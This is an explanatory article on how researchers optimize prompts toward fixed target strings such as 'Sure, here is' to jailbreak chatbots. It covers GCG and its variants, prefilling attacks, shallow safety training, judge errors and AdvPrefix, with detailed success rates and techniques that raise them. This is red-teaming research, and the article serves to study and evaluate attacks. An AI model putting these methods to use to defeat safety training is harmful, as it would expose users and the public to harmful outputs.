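# Fixed target strings as optimization objectives in alignment research

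## How is a prompt optimized toward a chosen output?

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer requests and decline some of them. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, want to know what such a model might do on inputs nobody has tried. There are too many inputs to try them all, so the researchers search by starting from a prompt, changing it, scoring the new version and keeping it if it scores better.

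Much research uses a very simple objective for the search. The researcher chooses a piece of text in advance, the *target string*, and looks for a prompt that makes the model output it. The target string can be a whole output or only its opening words. In tests of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to comply with requests it would normally refuse, the usual target is an *affirmative opening* such as "Sure, here is". In research on backdoors, the target is the *payload*, the output that someone has covertly trained a model to give whenever a particular trigger is in the input. Both kinds of research use the same search methods, which predate chatbots.

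### Tokens and decoding

Language models read and write text as tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks and spaces. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. Given a prompt of $n$ tokens, written $x_{1:n}$, the model computes the probability $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ of each token in the vocabulary coming next. Longer text is generated by repeatedly picking a token, appending it and running the model again on the extended text.

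Picking the token is a separate step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened the distribution. Temperature 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding. Researchers who count failures have to state which rule they used. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, ran ChatGPT and Claude models at temperature 0, but let Google's PaLM-2 sample at temperature 0.9 and counted a success if any of eight answers showed the behavior. A prompt that works on one draw in five passes an eight-draw test 83% of the time, whereas under greedy decoding it would either always work or always fail.

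### The token-forcing loss

Let the target string consist of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_H$, and let $x$ be the prompt. The probability that the model, sampling at temperature 1, writes exactly these tokens is a product:

$$P(t_{1:H} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The model must first produce $t_1$, then $t_2$ with $t_1$ already in place, and so on. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute with. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign makes lower values better:

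$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

This is the *token-forcing loss*, a name that Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) proposed in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. Papers more often call it cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. Each term is zero when the model gives the target token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. The objective is still in use. *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026) minimizes exactly this sum, averaged over a set of requests so that one added run of tokens works for all of them.

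Each term of the loss takes the earlier target tokens as given, so the third term measures how likely $t_3$ is after $t_1$ and $t_2$, even if the model would never have written $t_1$ on its own. Because the whole target is already in the input, one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) yields all $H$ probabilities. Computing the loss therefore takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to generate or read an answer.

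A more natural objective would be whether the answer shows the behavior, as decided by a *judge*, a model or classifier that reads the answer. Straznickas and colleagues considered using a classifier as the objective for their jailbreak entries and gave two reasons against it. First, a classifier needs many tokens of an answer. Generating them is slow, and because each step commits to one discrete token, it also breaks the chain of derivatives that would show how to change the prompt. Second, success is all or nothing, so two prompts that both end in a refusal get the same score even if one of them is close to working. The token-forcing loss gives them different scores, which a search can use to improve the prompt. For example, raising the probability of the first target token from one in a million to one in a thousand lowers that token's term in the loss by 6.9, even though the visible answer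 is the same refusal.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Tokens are discrete, so a prompt can't be changed in small continuous steps to lower $L$. The obvious method is to try every swap of a single token and keep the one that gives the lowest $L$. With 20 changeable positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each step takes about 640,000 forward passes.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method that Zou and colleagues introduced, uses derivatives to avoid most of this work. Inside the network every token has an embedding, a vector of numbers on which the later computation runs. The loss is a smooth function of these vectors even though only some vectors correspond to real tokens. One backward pass, the computation that yields derivatives, therefore gives an estimate for every possible swap at once. For replacing token $a$ by token $b$ at position $i$, the estimated change is

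$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a)^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} L$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings and $\nabla_{e_i} L$ is the gradient of the loss at that position. One step of GCG then goes as follows.

1. For each changeable position, list the $k$ tokens with the most favorable estimates.
2. Draw a batch of swaps at random from these lists, each changing one token.
3. Run every changed prompt through the model and compute its actual loss.
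4. Keep the changed prompt with the lowest loss, and begin again.

In the original experiments, the lists held 256 candidate tokens for each of 20 positions, giving 5,120 possible swaps, and each step scored 512 of them exactly. The procedure does not depend on the content of the target string. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes the same loop in order to study what optimized prompts consist of, rather than to produce jailbreaks.

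The gradient only estimates the effect of a swap, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the current token and a swap moves far from that token. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the estimate multiplies how well a swap lines up with the downhill direction by how far the swap moves, so a large move in a poor direction can outrank a small one in a good direction. It therefore ranks swaps by direction first. Computing the gradient also takes time, so *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) predicts it from the model's internal states instead. For a one-step attack on embeddings, this gave 532% more successful attacks per unit of time, though a smaller share of attempts succeeded.

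A search that always keeps the prompt with the lowest loss can also get stuck where no single swap helps but a combination would. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, let the search occasionally accept slightly worse prompts. On a small Llama model, the share of answers without refusal phrases rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, while the share that GPT-4o judged harmful hardly changed.

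Success also depends on where the changeable tokens sit. Most work puts them after the request, but *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tests putting them in front. It measures the *attack success rate*, the share of test requests for which the judge finds the behavior. Moving the tokens to the front raised this rate from 45% to 60% on one Qwen model but lowered it from 94% to 71% on a Mistral model. Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to force a string from 120 seconds to 17 by adjusting GCG's settings. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no suitable prompt exists, because the search may have looked in the wrong place or stopped too early.

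### When the better score is the worse prompt

Suppose a target string has three tokens and a search has found two prompts. Prompt A gives each target token a probability of 0.55. Prompt B gives the first two tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the last one 0.30.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the target tokens | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.30 |
| Token-forcing loss | 1.79 | 1.22 |
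| Chance of the full string when sampling | 17% | 29% |
| Greedy decoding | writes the target string | leaves it at the third token |
| Mellowmax loss, $\omega = 1$ | 0.598 | 0.579 |
| Mellowmax loss, $\omega = 2$ | 0.598 | 0.739 |

GCG would keep B, which has the lower loss. But suppose that at B's third position another token has probability 0.60. Greedy decoding picks that token, so the target string never appears. With A, no other token can have a probability above 0.45, so greedy decoding produces the whole string every time. The loss measures the string's probability under sampling, so B is the better prompt for a tester who samples. The loss can misrank prompts for greedy decoding, which picks only the most probable token at each position.

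Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, observed this in practice on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. They examined GCG suffixes that failed despite a low total loss, and found that most of the remaining loss was on the first target token. The rest of the affirmative opening was likely given its first word, but that first word was unlikely, so the model began with something like "Sorry" and went on to refuse. When Liao and Sun tried every candidate the search had sampled instead of relying on the loss ranking, the attack success rate on 30 test requests rose from 20% to 77%. Part of that gain comes from making many thousands of attempts instead of one, and low-loss suffixes did succeed more often than others. But for the request whose candidates they plotted, many suffixes with higher losses also succeeded.

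The link between loss and output can be even looser in diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. GCG has to estimate their loss from random samples. In *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026), the loss fluctuated from step to step, and the only prompt that worked in one set of candidates had the third-worst loss.

### The mellowmax loss

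For greedy decoding, the place to watch is the token where the model is most likely to leave the target. Straznickas and colleagues therefore considered minimizing the largest of the per-token losses instead of their sum. They softened the maximum with a function called mellowmax, which Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed for a quite different purpose, the training of agents by reward. With $\ell_i = -\log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$ for the loss on the $i$-th target token, it reads

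$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_H) = \frac{1}{\omega} \log\left( \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} e^{\omega \ell_i} \right)$$

As $\omega$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, which ranks prompts the same way as the token-forcing loss. As $\omega$ grows, it approaches the maximum. At intermediate values, every token has some influence, and the least likely one has the most. The derivative with respect to $\ell_i$ is $e^{\omega \ell_i}$ divided by the sum of all such terms, so at $\omega = 2$ the third token of prompt B gets 84% of the weight, compared with a third in an ordinary average.

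The table above shows that mellowmax ranks prompt A first only if $\omega$ is large enough. At $\omega = 1$, prompt B still ranks first. The order flips at about $\omega = 1.1$, and at $\omega = 2$ prompt A is clearly ahead. The required value depends on the probabilities involved, which a searcher does not know beforehand.

The evidence that mellowmax helps in practice is encouraging but limited. In comments on the LessWrong copy of *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, the team reported a quick test with 80 target strings and four starting points for each, stopping after 50 steps. Plain GCG forced the target string in fewer than one in eight runs, while GCG with mellowmax did so in more than one in five. The team cautioned that the contest's organizers had trained the models to resist the ordinary-loss version of GCG, so any unfamiliar objective might have had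 an advantage.

Mellowmax also doesn't account for the probabilities of rival tokens. Greedy decoding picks a target token with probability 0.30 if its strongest rival has 0.10, but not if the rival has 0.60, yet the target token's loss is the same in both cases. *PAL* (2024) compares the target token with its strongest rival, using a loss borrowed from attacks on image classifiers. For each target token, the loss is the strongest rival's logit (the raw number that a model converts into a probability) minus the target token's logit, or zero once the target token leads. Prompt A gets 0, and Prompt B gets $\log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69$, all from the third token. In the *PAL* experiments, this loss worked better than the ordinary loss.

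In the same work, Llama-2-7B nearly always began its answers with a space token, which readers do not see. Because the search optimizes for the exact target string, a target that started directly with a word required the prompt to overcome this tendency as well as any tendency to refuse. Adding the space to the start of the target raised GCG's attack success rate from 56% to 80%, with no change to the model or its safety training.

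### From HotFlip to GCG

Using one gradient to rank all swaps goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them by topic. *HotFlip* estimated the effect of every possible character change with one forward and one backward pass, instead of querying the classifier separately for each change. The search raised the loss on the correct label and counted any wrong label as success, so it had no target string.

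In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues chose a wrong output and searched for one short sequence of tokens that would lower the loss on that output for any input. For a film review classifier, the target was a label, and adding three words cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. For a model that answers questions about a paragraph, the target was a fixed phrase, and only an exact match counted as success. The best added text for "who" questions succeeded 48% of the time. For GPT-2, which generates free text, the researchers saw a problem with fixed targets before these methods were applied to chatbots: a good language model continues the user's text grammatically, so no single string can follow every input. They instead targeted a set of texts with similar content, and eventually used thirty handwritten sentences.

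*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search to find out which facts and skills a model had picked up in training. It looked for prompts that made the model fill in a blank with the target, which was the correct answer. The search has two stages, which GCG later adopted. The gradient selects a short list of tokens, and forward passes then score the list exactly. With these prompts, the model's top guess was the right fact 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. Shin and colleagues regarded any such figure as a lower bound on the model's knowledge, because a poor prompt can fail to draw out a fact the model has learned.

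*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) places GCG at the end of this line of methods and treats them as variants of one idea that differ in which tokens they change and in what order. The procedures of AutoPrompt and GCG do differ only slightly. AutoPrompt picks one position and tries replacements there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions at once. But when Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of forward passes per step, GCG made the open model Vicuna-7B output an exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

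Those models date from 2023. Two years later, Tan and colleagues ran GCG against GPT-OSS-20B, an open 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. GPT-4o classified only 4.0% of its answers to a standard set of harmful requests as harmful. The figure was 12.3% for requests to write harmful code. Tan and colleagues used small batches and 200 steps to save computing time, so the low figures reflect a short search as well as a more resistant model.

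### The failure itself, or a stand-in for it

AdvBench, the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built, uses target strings differently in its two halves. The first half is a list of 500 harmful strings, 16 tokens long on average. The model fails if it outputs one of them exactly, so no judge is necessary. The second half is a list of 500 harmful requests, and any answer that makes a reasonable attempt to comply counts as a failure. No single string could cover all such answers, so the search targets an affirmative opening, in the hope that a complying answer will follow. Somebody still has to check what the model wrote after that opening.

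Success rates for exact strings and harmful behaviors can differ widely. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt elicited only a quarter of the exact strings but produced the harmful behavior for 95% of the requests. Testing only the exact strings would have made the model seem fairly robust against AutoPrompt.

Judging answers by surface signs can also overstate an attack's success. When Tan and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, GCG had a 93.3% success rate on a small Qwen model. The rate was 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the same answers by their content.

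When the target string is only a stand-in for the desired behavior, lowering the loss further may not produce more of that behavior. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on four open models and tested it on other models during the optimization. Success on the other models rose during the first half of the run and then began to decline, while the loss on the four source models kept falling slowly.

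The table sorts the main uses of target strings by this distinction. Some rows have a mixed answer, because the string can be the failure in one respect and a stand-in in another.

| Use | Target string | Who chooses it | Failure itself or stand-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak tests, by request | An affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is" | The tester | Stand-in for an answer that complies |
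| Jailbreak tests, by exact output | A complete harmful sentence | The benchmark's authors | The failure itself |
| Backdoor triggers | The payload | The backdoor's author; the tester has to know it | The failure itself as an output, but a stand-in for finding the planted trigger |
| Hidden capabilities | The correct answer to a question or task | The tester, from an answer key | Stand-in for the ability to work it out |
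| Memorized text | A passage from the training data | The tester, from a known document | The failure itself, provided the prompt does not supply the passage |
| Behavior search | One sentence that would show the behavior | The tester | Stand-in for every other wording of it |

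## Why do jailbreak tests aim at "Sure, here is", and what does the model write next?

Testers want to know whether a chatbot will comply with a harmful request, and they target the opening "Sure, here is" only because a model that writes it may go on to write the rest of a complying answer. A language model continues from whatever it has already written, and in ordinary writing a sentence that promises instructions is usually followed by the instructions.

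Testers can use *prefilling* to check, without any search, whether a model that starts with "Sure, here is" goes on to comply. They write the first tokens of the model's answer themselves and let the model continue from there. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) attribute GCG's choice of an affirmative opening as its target to the success of prefilling.

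### How deep safety training goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how often a model gives a harmful answer when the beginning of that answer is written for it. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, then prefilled the beginnings of those answers into Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 judged almost none of the model's answers harmful without prefilling. The share rose to 42% with five prefilled tokens and 57% with forty, so most of the effect came from the first five. Even with forty, more than two in five continuations were judged harmless.

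Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat started its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. The researchers also tested base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening lowered the rate from 85.4% to 1.0% for a base model from Google's Gemma family. So a model can look safe even if it has learned only how to start its reply to a harmful request.

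To see whether trained models had in fact taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model, token by token, along the harmful answers. At position $k$ of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

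where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. The divergence is zero where the two models give every token the same probability. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

Ordinary training methods make this outcome likely. When people write example answers for a model to imitate, they don't write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. When developers reward or penalize the model's own answers, a model that opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one. Qi and colleagues give an extreme case. Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of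 the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer then has probability 0, although training has changed the probability of only its first token.

They also tried to remove the shortcut. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, and in half of the cases placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal that the model had to learn. The attack success rate with forty prefilled tokens fell from 57% to 4.5%, which is unsurprising because the training covered almost exactly that situation. The result for GCG is stronger evidence, because the training included no optimized prompts. GCG's success rate on AdvBench requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Some of that drop may come from the other half of the training cases, in which the model learned to refuse from the first token. Still, the result fits the view that "Sure, here is" works as a target because safety training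 does little to cover what the model writes after it.

*ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defenses, still applies this diagnosis to models newer than Llama-2, treating it as known that safety training in current models acts almost exclusively on the first few output tokens.

The best recent evidence on prefilling is more mixed. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 styles of prefilled text on 50 models whose weights anyone can download. They allowed five attempts per request and counted a success only if two separate judges rated the answer harmful. With the best style for each model, most of the large recent models gave harmful answers to between 74% and more than 90% of requests. Plain agreement did much worse, averaging 19.6% across six of these models for an opening like "Sure, I can help you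 with that" and 47.1% for one that also named the request. The second opening is closer to the usual target in jailbreak tests, "Sure, here is" plus a restatement of the request, but it still failed more often than it worked.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, complicate the bet further. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of the reasoning, several models wrote harmful material there and then refused in the final answer. They counted these cases as successes because the material was typically well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. A judge that reads only the final answer would count them as refusals. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mostly rejected harmful requests in its reasoning. Prefilling there succeeded for only 25% of requests, even with all 23 styles combined, but prefilling at a later stage was far more effective.

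### What the search would ideally maximize

The tester's real aim is a prompt that makes the behavior likely in any wording. Let $B$ be the set of all answers that show the behavior. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, call the following the *oracle objective*:

$$L_{\text{oracle}}(x) = -\log \sum_{y \in B} p(y \mid x)$$

The sum includes the probability of every answer in $B$, so a lower loss always means a higher chance of the behavior. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because $B$ contains far too many answers to list. Sampling answers and judging them gives an estimate but takes a lot of computation. If one answer in 10,000 shows the behavior, a tester needs thousands of samples to see a single case, and GCG would need that many for each of the hundreds of prompts it compares at every step.

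The token-forcing loss replaces this sum with the probability of the opening, $p(t_{1:H} \mid x)$, which is itself a sum over all answers that start with the target string. Some of these answers comply with the request, while others stop after the opening, take it back or turn the request into a joke. The sum also leaves out every complying answer that starts differently.

Writing $T$ for the event that the answer starts with the target string makes the gap explicit:

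$$P(B \mid x) = P(T \mid x)\,P(B \mid T, x) + P(\text{not } T \mid x)\,P(B \mid \text{not } T, x)$$

The loss depends only on $P(T \mid x)$. An objective is *misspecified* if a search can meet it without producing the behavior, which happens here when $P(B \mid T, x)$ is low. It is *overconstrained* if it requires one wording when many others would show the same behavior. The search then works to raise $P(T \mid x)$, and making the other wordings more likely does not lower the loss.

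Both faults appear in a small example with two new prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the affirmative opening | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Share showing the behavior after that opening | 10% | 10% |
| Share showing the behavior after any other opening | 0% | 50% |
| Total chance of the behavior | 0.09 | 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 |
| Token-forcing loss | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| Oracle loss | 2.41 | 0.87 |

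A search for the fixed target keeps prompt A, although prompt B produces the behavior more than four times as often. Further optimization hardly helps. If the search made the opening certain and the behavior still followed it 10% of the time, the total probability of the behavior would rise only from 0.09 to 0.10.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe the problem with a term from earlier work on testing defenses. An objective is *consistent* if a better score always means more of the behavior of interest. The oracle objective is consistent as long as the judge that decides what belongs to $B$ is right. The affirmative objective is not consistent, so they point out that even an all-powerful optimizer could end with an unsuccessful attack. In one of their examples, GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a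 probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly, almost mockingly. Low attack success under this objective may therefore reflect a poor objective rather than a robust model.

### What the models wrote after the opening

Zhu and colleagues examined how often this happens. They picked 50 highly harmful requests from AdvBench, ran 800 GCG attacks on four models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B), and labeled all 800 answers by hand. To count as a success, an answer had to comply, be complete and be faithful to the request, meaning on topic, detailed and realistic.

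They sorted the failures into three groups. A *direct refusal* does not comply at all. An *incomplete* answer stops after the opening or adds only a disclaimer. An *unfaithful* answer goes on at length about something harmless. For example, when asked about planting a bomb, one model wrote the affirmative opening and then gave advice on choosing, planting and watering seeds. Another answer moved the request into the plot of a video game.

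The table gives the breakdown for 20-token suffixes, as scored by a judge that Zhu and colleagues built to apply these stricter standards.

| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

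Attacks on Llama-2 and Gemma-2 have similar success rates, but they fail for different reasons. On Llama-2, the search usually failed to get past the refusal, which a better search might fix. On Gemma-2, it got past the refusal 96% of the time, but the answer was still nearly always useless to an attacker.

The loss was a poor guide to success in the hand-labeled sample, where prompts with lower losses did not succeed more often. As the loss fell, direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful answers took their place, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Liao and Sun described a different case, in which a low total loss hid an unlikely first token and the model never produced the opening. Here the model produced the opening, but the answer that followed failed.

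Letting the search control more of the prompt leads to the same conclusion. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens lowered the final losses. On Llama-2, where refusals had been the main obstacle, success doubled to 26.1%. On Llama-3 it rose only to 16.4%, and on Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 it fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues also let GCG write the whole prompt, so that the request itself appeared only in the target string. Direct refusals on Gemma-2 dropped to 0.7%, but success was only 7.4%, and 81.9% of answers were unfaithful. The fixed opening did better in this setting on Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, where it succeeded 42.1% and 47.0% of the time.

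To test whether the failures occurred because the search stopped short of a loss of zero, Zhu and colleagues prefilled the response with "Sure, here is" and the restated request, which guaranteed the target string. Direct refusals disappeared, but incomplete and unfaithful answers remained common, and success was not much higher than with GCG.

Prefilling isn't a perfect substitute for an optimized prompt, however, because the prompt can also affect what follows the opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 GCG suffixes for a small Gemma-2 model, each optimized for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Even with an affirmative opening prefilled, many of these suffixes had a higher success rate than a meaningless suffix. The researchers then blocked information in the model from flowing from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the answer. For most suffixes, this made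 more than 60% of previously successful attacks fail, even with the opening prefilled. So besides producing "Sure", the suffixes also raised $P(B \mid T, x)$, which the loss doesn't measure. That may help explain why suffixes made with the same kind of objective differed so much in how often they succeeded. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Researchers had seen models back out of a forced opening before. In the red-teaming part of the 2023 competition, teams had to elicit 50 undesirable behaviors from Llama-2 chat models, with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) that urged the model to be safe. Straznickas and colleagues forced the model to begin with various handwritten openings, but found that this often failed to elicit the behavior. In one answer, the model cheerfully agreed to help, added a laughing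 emoji, wrote "Just kidding" and refused. In another, it began the requested text, then stopped mid-sentence and declined. The team was surprised at how often this happened, but gave no counts.

These reports are hard to reconcile with the table, where Llama-2 has no incomplete answers. The competition's compulsory safety prompt may explain the difference. Models sometimes recovered after the opening before 2024, but Zhu and colleagues found much more of this in the newer models. They suspect that developers had trained those models on the standard openings, either to avoid them or to recover after writing them. Some researchers now do this openly. *INSEP* (2026) trains a model to refuse after affirmative openings drawn at random from a pool of 86, so that the refusal doesn't depend on one string. If such training becomes more common, an affirmative opening will be a less reliable sign of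 what the rest of the answer contains.

### When the model would have said "Here"

The evidence so far concerns misspecification. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the target was overconstrained. Llama-3 rarely starts an answer with "Sure" but often starts with "Here", so they changed the target from "Sure, here is" to "Here is", kept the restated request, and ran GCG again. The final losses were lower, and success rates stayed the same or rose slightly.

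This shows that the standard opening is harder to reach than it needs to be. It is weaker evidence that the difficulty prevents many attacks from succeeding, and part of the lower loss may only reflect a shorter string. The leading space in the *PAL* experiments is a clearer case, since matching the model's habit there raised the success rate. Zhu and colleagues raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80% by selecting openings for each model and request, in tests where GCG wrote the whole prompt.

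### How judges hid the problem

Judges often accepted the opening as proof of the behavior, which may be one reason earlier tests didn't show that nine in ten attacks were failing. Zhu and colleagues compared their hand labels with the verdicts of judges from three jailbreak benchmarks, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. On Gemma-2, the labelers found a success rate of 10%, while the judges put it as high as nearly 40%. The judges' errors came from incomplete and unfaithful answers, which contain the affirmative opening and look like compliance at a glance. No judge classified a direct refusal as a success. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' developers had worked with answers from older models, which mostly either refused outright or complied.

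The choice of judge can also change a comparison between models. For prompts that GCG generated from scratch, the measured success rate against Llama-3 was 38.0% with JailbreakBench's judge, 27.8% with HarmBench's, 14.5% with StrongREJECT's and 14.1% with the stricter judge by Zhu and colleagues. Against Llama-3.1, all four rates were between 41% and 48%. The two models are therefore fairly close when measured with JailbreakBench's judge, but Llama-3.1 fails more than three times as often when measured with the judge by Zhu and colleagues.

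The stricter judge agreed with the human labels in 91.8% of cases on average, compared with 85.5% to 89.3% for the other judges. Agreement rates can be misleading when nearly all attacks fail. On Gemma-2, the stricter judge agreed with the human labels 86.0% of the time, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed about 90% of the time without identifying any successful attacks.

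Judges can err in the other direction too. Gao (2026) checked several judges against human majority votes on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation data. The dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models rarely flagged harmless answers, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. If 40 of 100 answers were harmful and these error rates carried over, the classifier would report about 47 successes, while the chat models would report between 3 and about 30.

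## What can replace a fixed opening as the objective in jailbreak tests?

A tester who stops using a fixed opening such as "Sure, here is" still needs a number that a search can minimize. The oracle objective, which adds up the probability of every harmful answer, would be ideal, but estimating it for each candidate prompt takes too many samples. Researchers have built objectives that need fewer samples and are meant to approximate it more closely than a fixed opening does. Each removes some of the tester's wording but makes the result depend on something else.

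| Objective | What the search does | What the result depends on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen openings | Raises the probability of openings picked for one model and one request | The pool of candidates and the judge that picks from it |
| Sampled targets | Raises the probability of an answer the model has just produced | What turns up in a limited number of samples |
| Refusal suppression | Lowers the probability of a refusal | The list of refusals |
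| Activation targets | Weakens an internal signal linked to refusal | The examples that the tester used to locate the signal |
| Expected judge score | Raises the average score a judge gives to the model's answers | The judge and the few answers it scores |

### Openings chosen for the model

Zhu and colleagues keep the target string but choose it more carefully. Their method, AdvPrefix, collects candidate openings from uncensored models, which are chat models that someone has retrained not to refuse. It then measures two things about each candidate $t$. One is how often the model under test goes on to a harmful answer when the tester prefills $t$. The other is how likely the model already is to write $t$ in reply to a starting prompt $x_0$ that no search has changed. A weighted sum ranks the candidates:

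$$\text{score}(t) = w \log \hat{P}(B \mid T, x_0) + \log p(t \mid x_0)$$

These are estimates of the two factors in $P(T \mid x)\,P(B \mid T, x)$, the part of the total probability of harm that runs through the target string. With $w = 1$, the score would be the logarithm of their product, which estimates the chance that, before any optimization, the model writes this opening and then a harmful answer. Zhu and colleagues set $w$ much higher. That makes sense because the search will later raise the probability of the opening, but nothing in the loss will improve what comes after it. When one quantity is higher, the other is often lower, since longer openings lead to harmful answers more often but the model is less likely to produce them.

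The ranking helps only if prefilling results on a simple prompt carry over to the optimized prompt, which doesn't exist yet. Zhu and colleagues tested this on four models and 50 requests and found that the success rates on the two kinds of prompt correlate.

The method can also use a set $S$ of several openings at once:

$$L_S(x) = -\log \sum_{t \in S} p(t \mid x)$$

The loss has to sum the openings' probabilities before taking the logarithm. If a prompt gives each of two openings a probability of 0.3, the loss is $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$, the same as if one opening had all of the 0.6. Averaging the two losses would reward prompts that keep both openings likely, which testers don't need. Zhu and colleagues also require that no opening in the set be the beginning of another, so that the sum never counts an answer twice.

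The table shows success rates under their strict judge. GCG added a 20-token suffix to the request in the first three columns of results and generated the whole prompt in the last two.

| Model | Suffix: fixed opening | Suffix: one chosen opening | Suffix: four chosen openings | Whole prompt: fixed opening | Whole prompt: one chosen opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 42.1% | 72.6% |
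| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 54.6% | 54.0% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 7.4% | 51.2% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing a good opening. Using several adds little, and four openings clearly beat one only on Llama-3.1. The gain also appears with AutoDAN, a search method other than GCG that writes more readable prompts. Its success on Llama-3 rose from 5.2% to 77.9%.

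On Gemma-2, using one chosen opening cut unfaithful answers from 67.8% to 35.0% but raised direct refusals from 4.0% to 17.0%. So the new target was harder to reach, but attacks that reached it were much more likely to get a faithful answer. On Llama-3, refusals and incomplete answers both became rarer.

The judge that selected the openings also scored the results, so the evaluation could be circular. For whole prompts on Llama-3, however, the judges from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT put success with the chosen openings at 82% to 84%, slightly above the selecting judge's 79.5%. They were even more lenient on Gemma-2. Zhu and colleagues also used a model to compare each answer with one from an uncensored model. Answers obtained with chosen openings won 30% to 50% of these comparisons, versus about 10% for the fixed opening.

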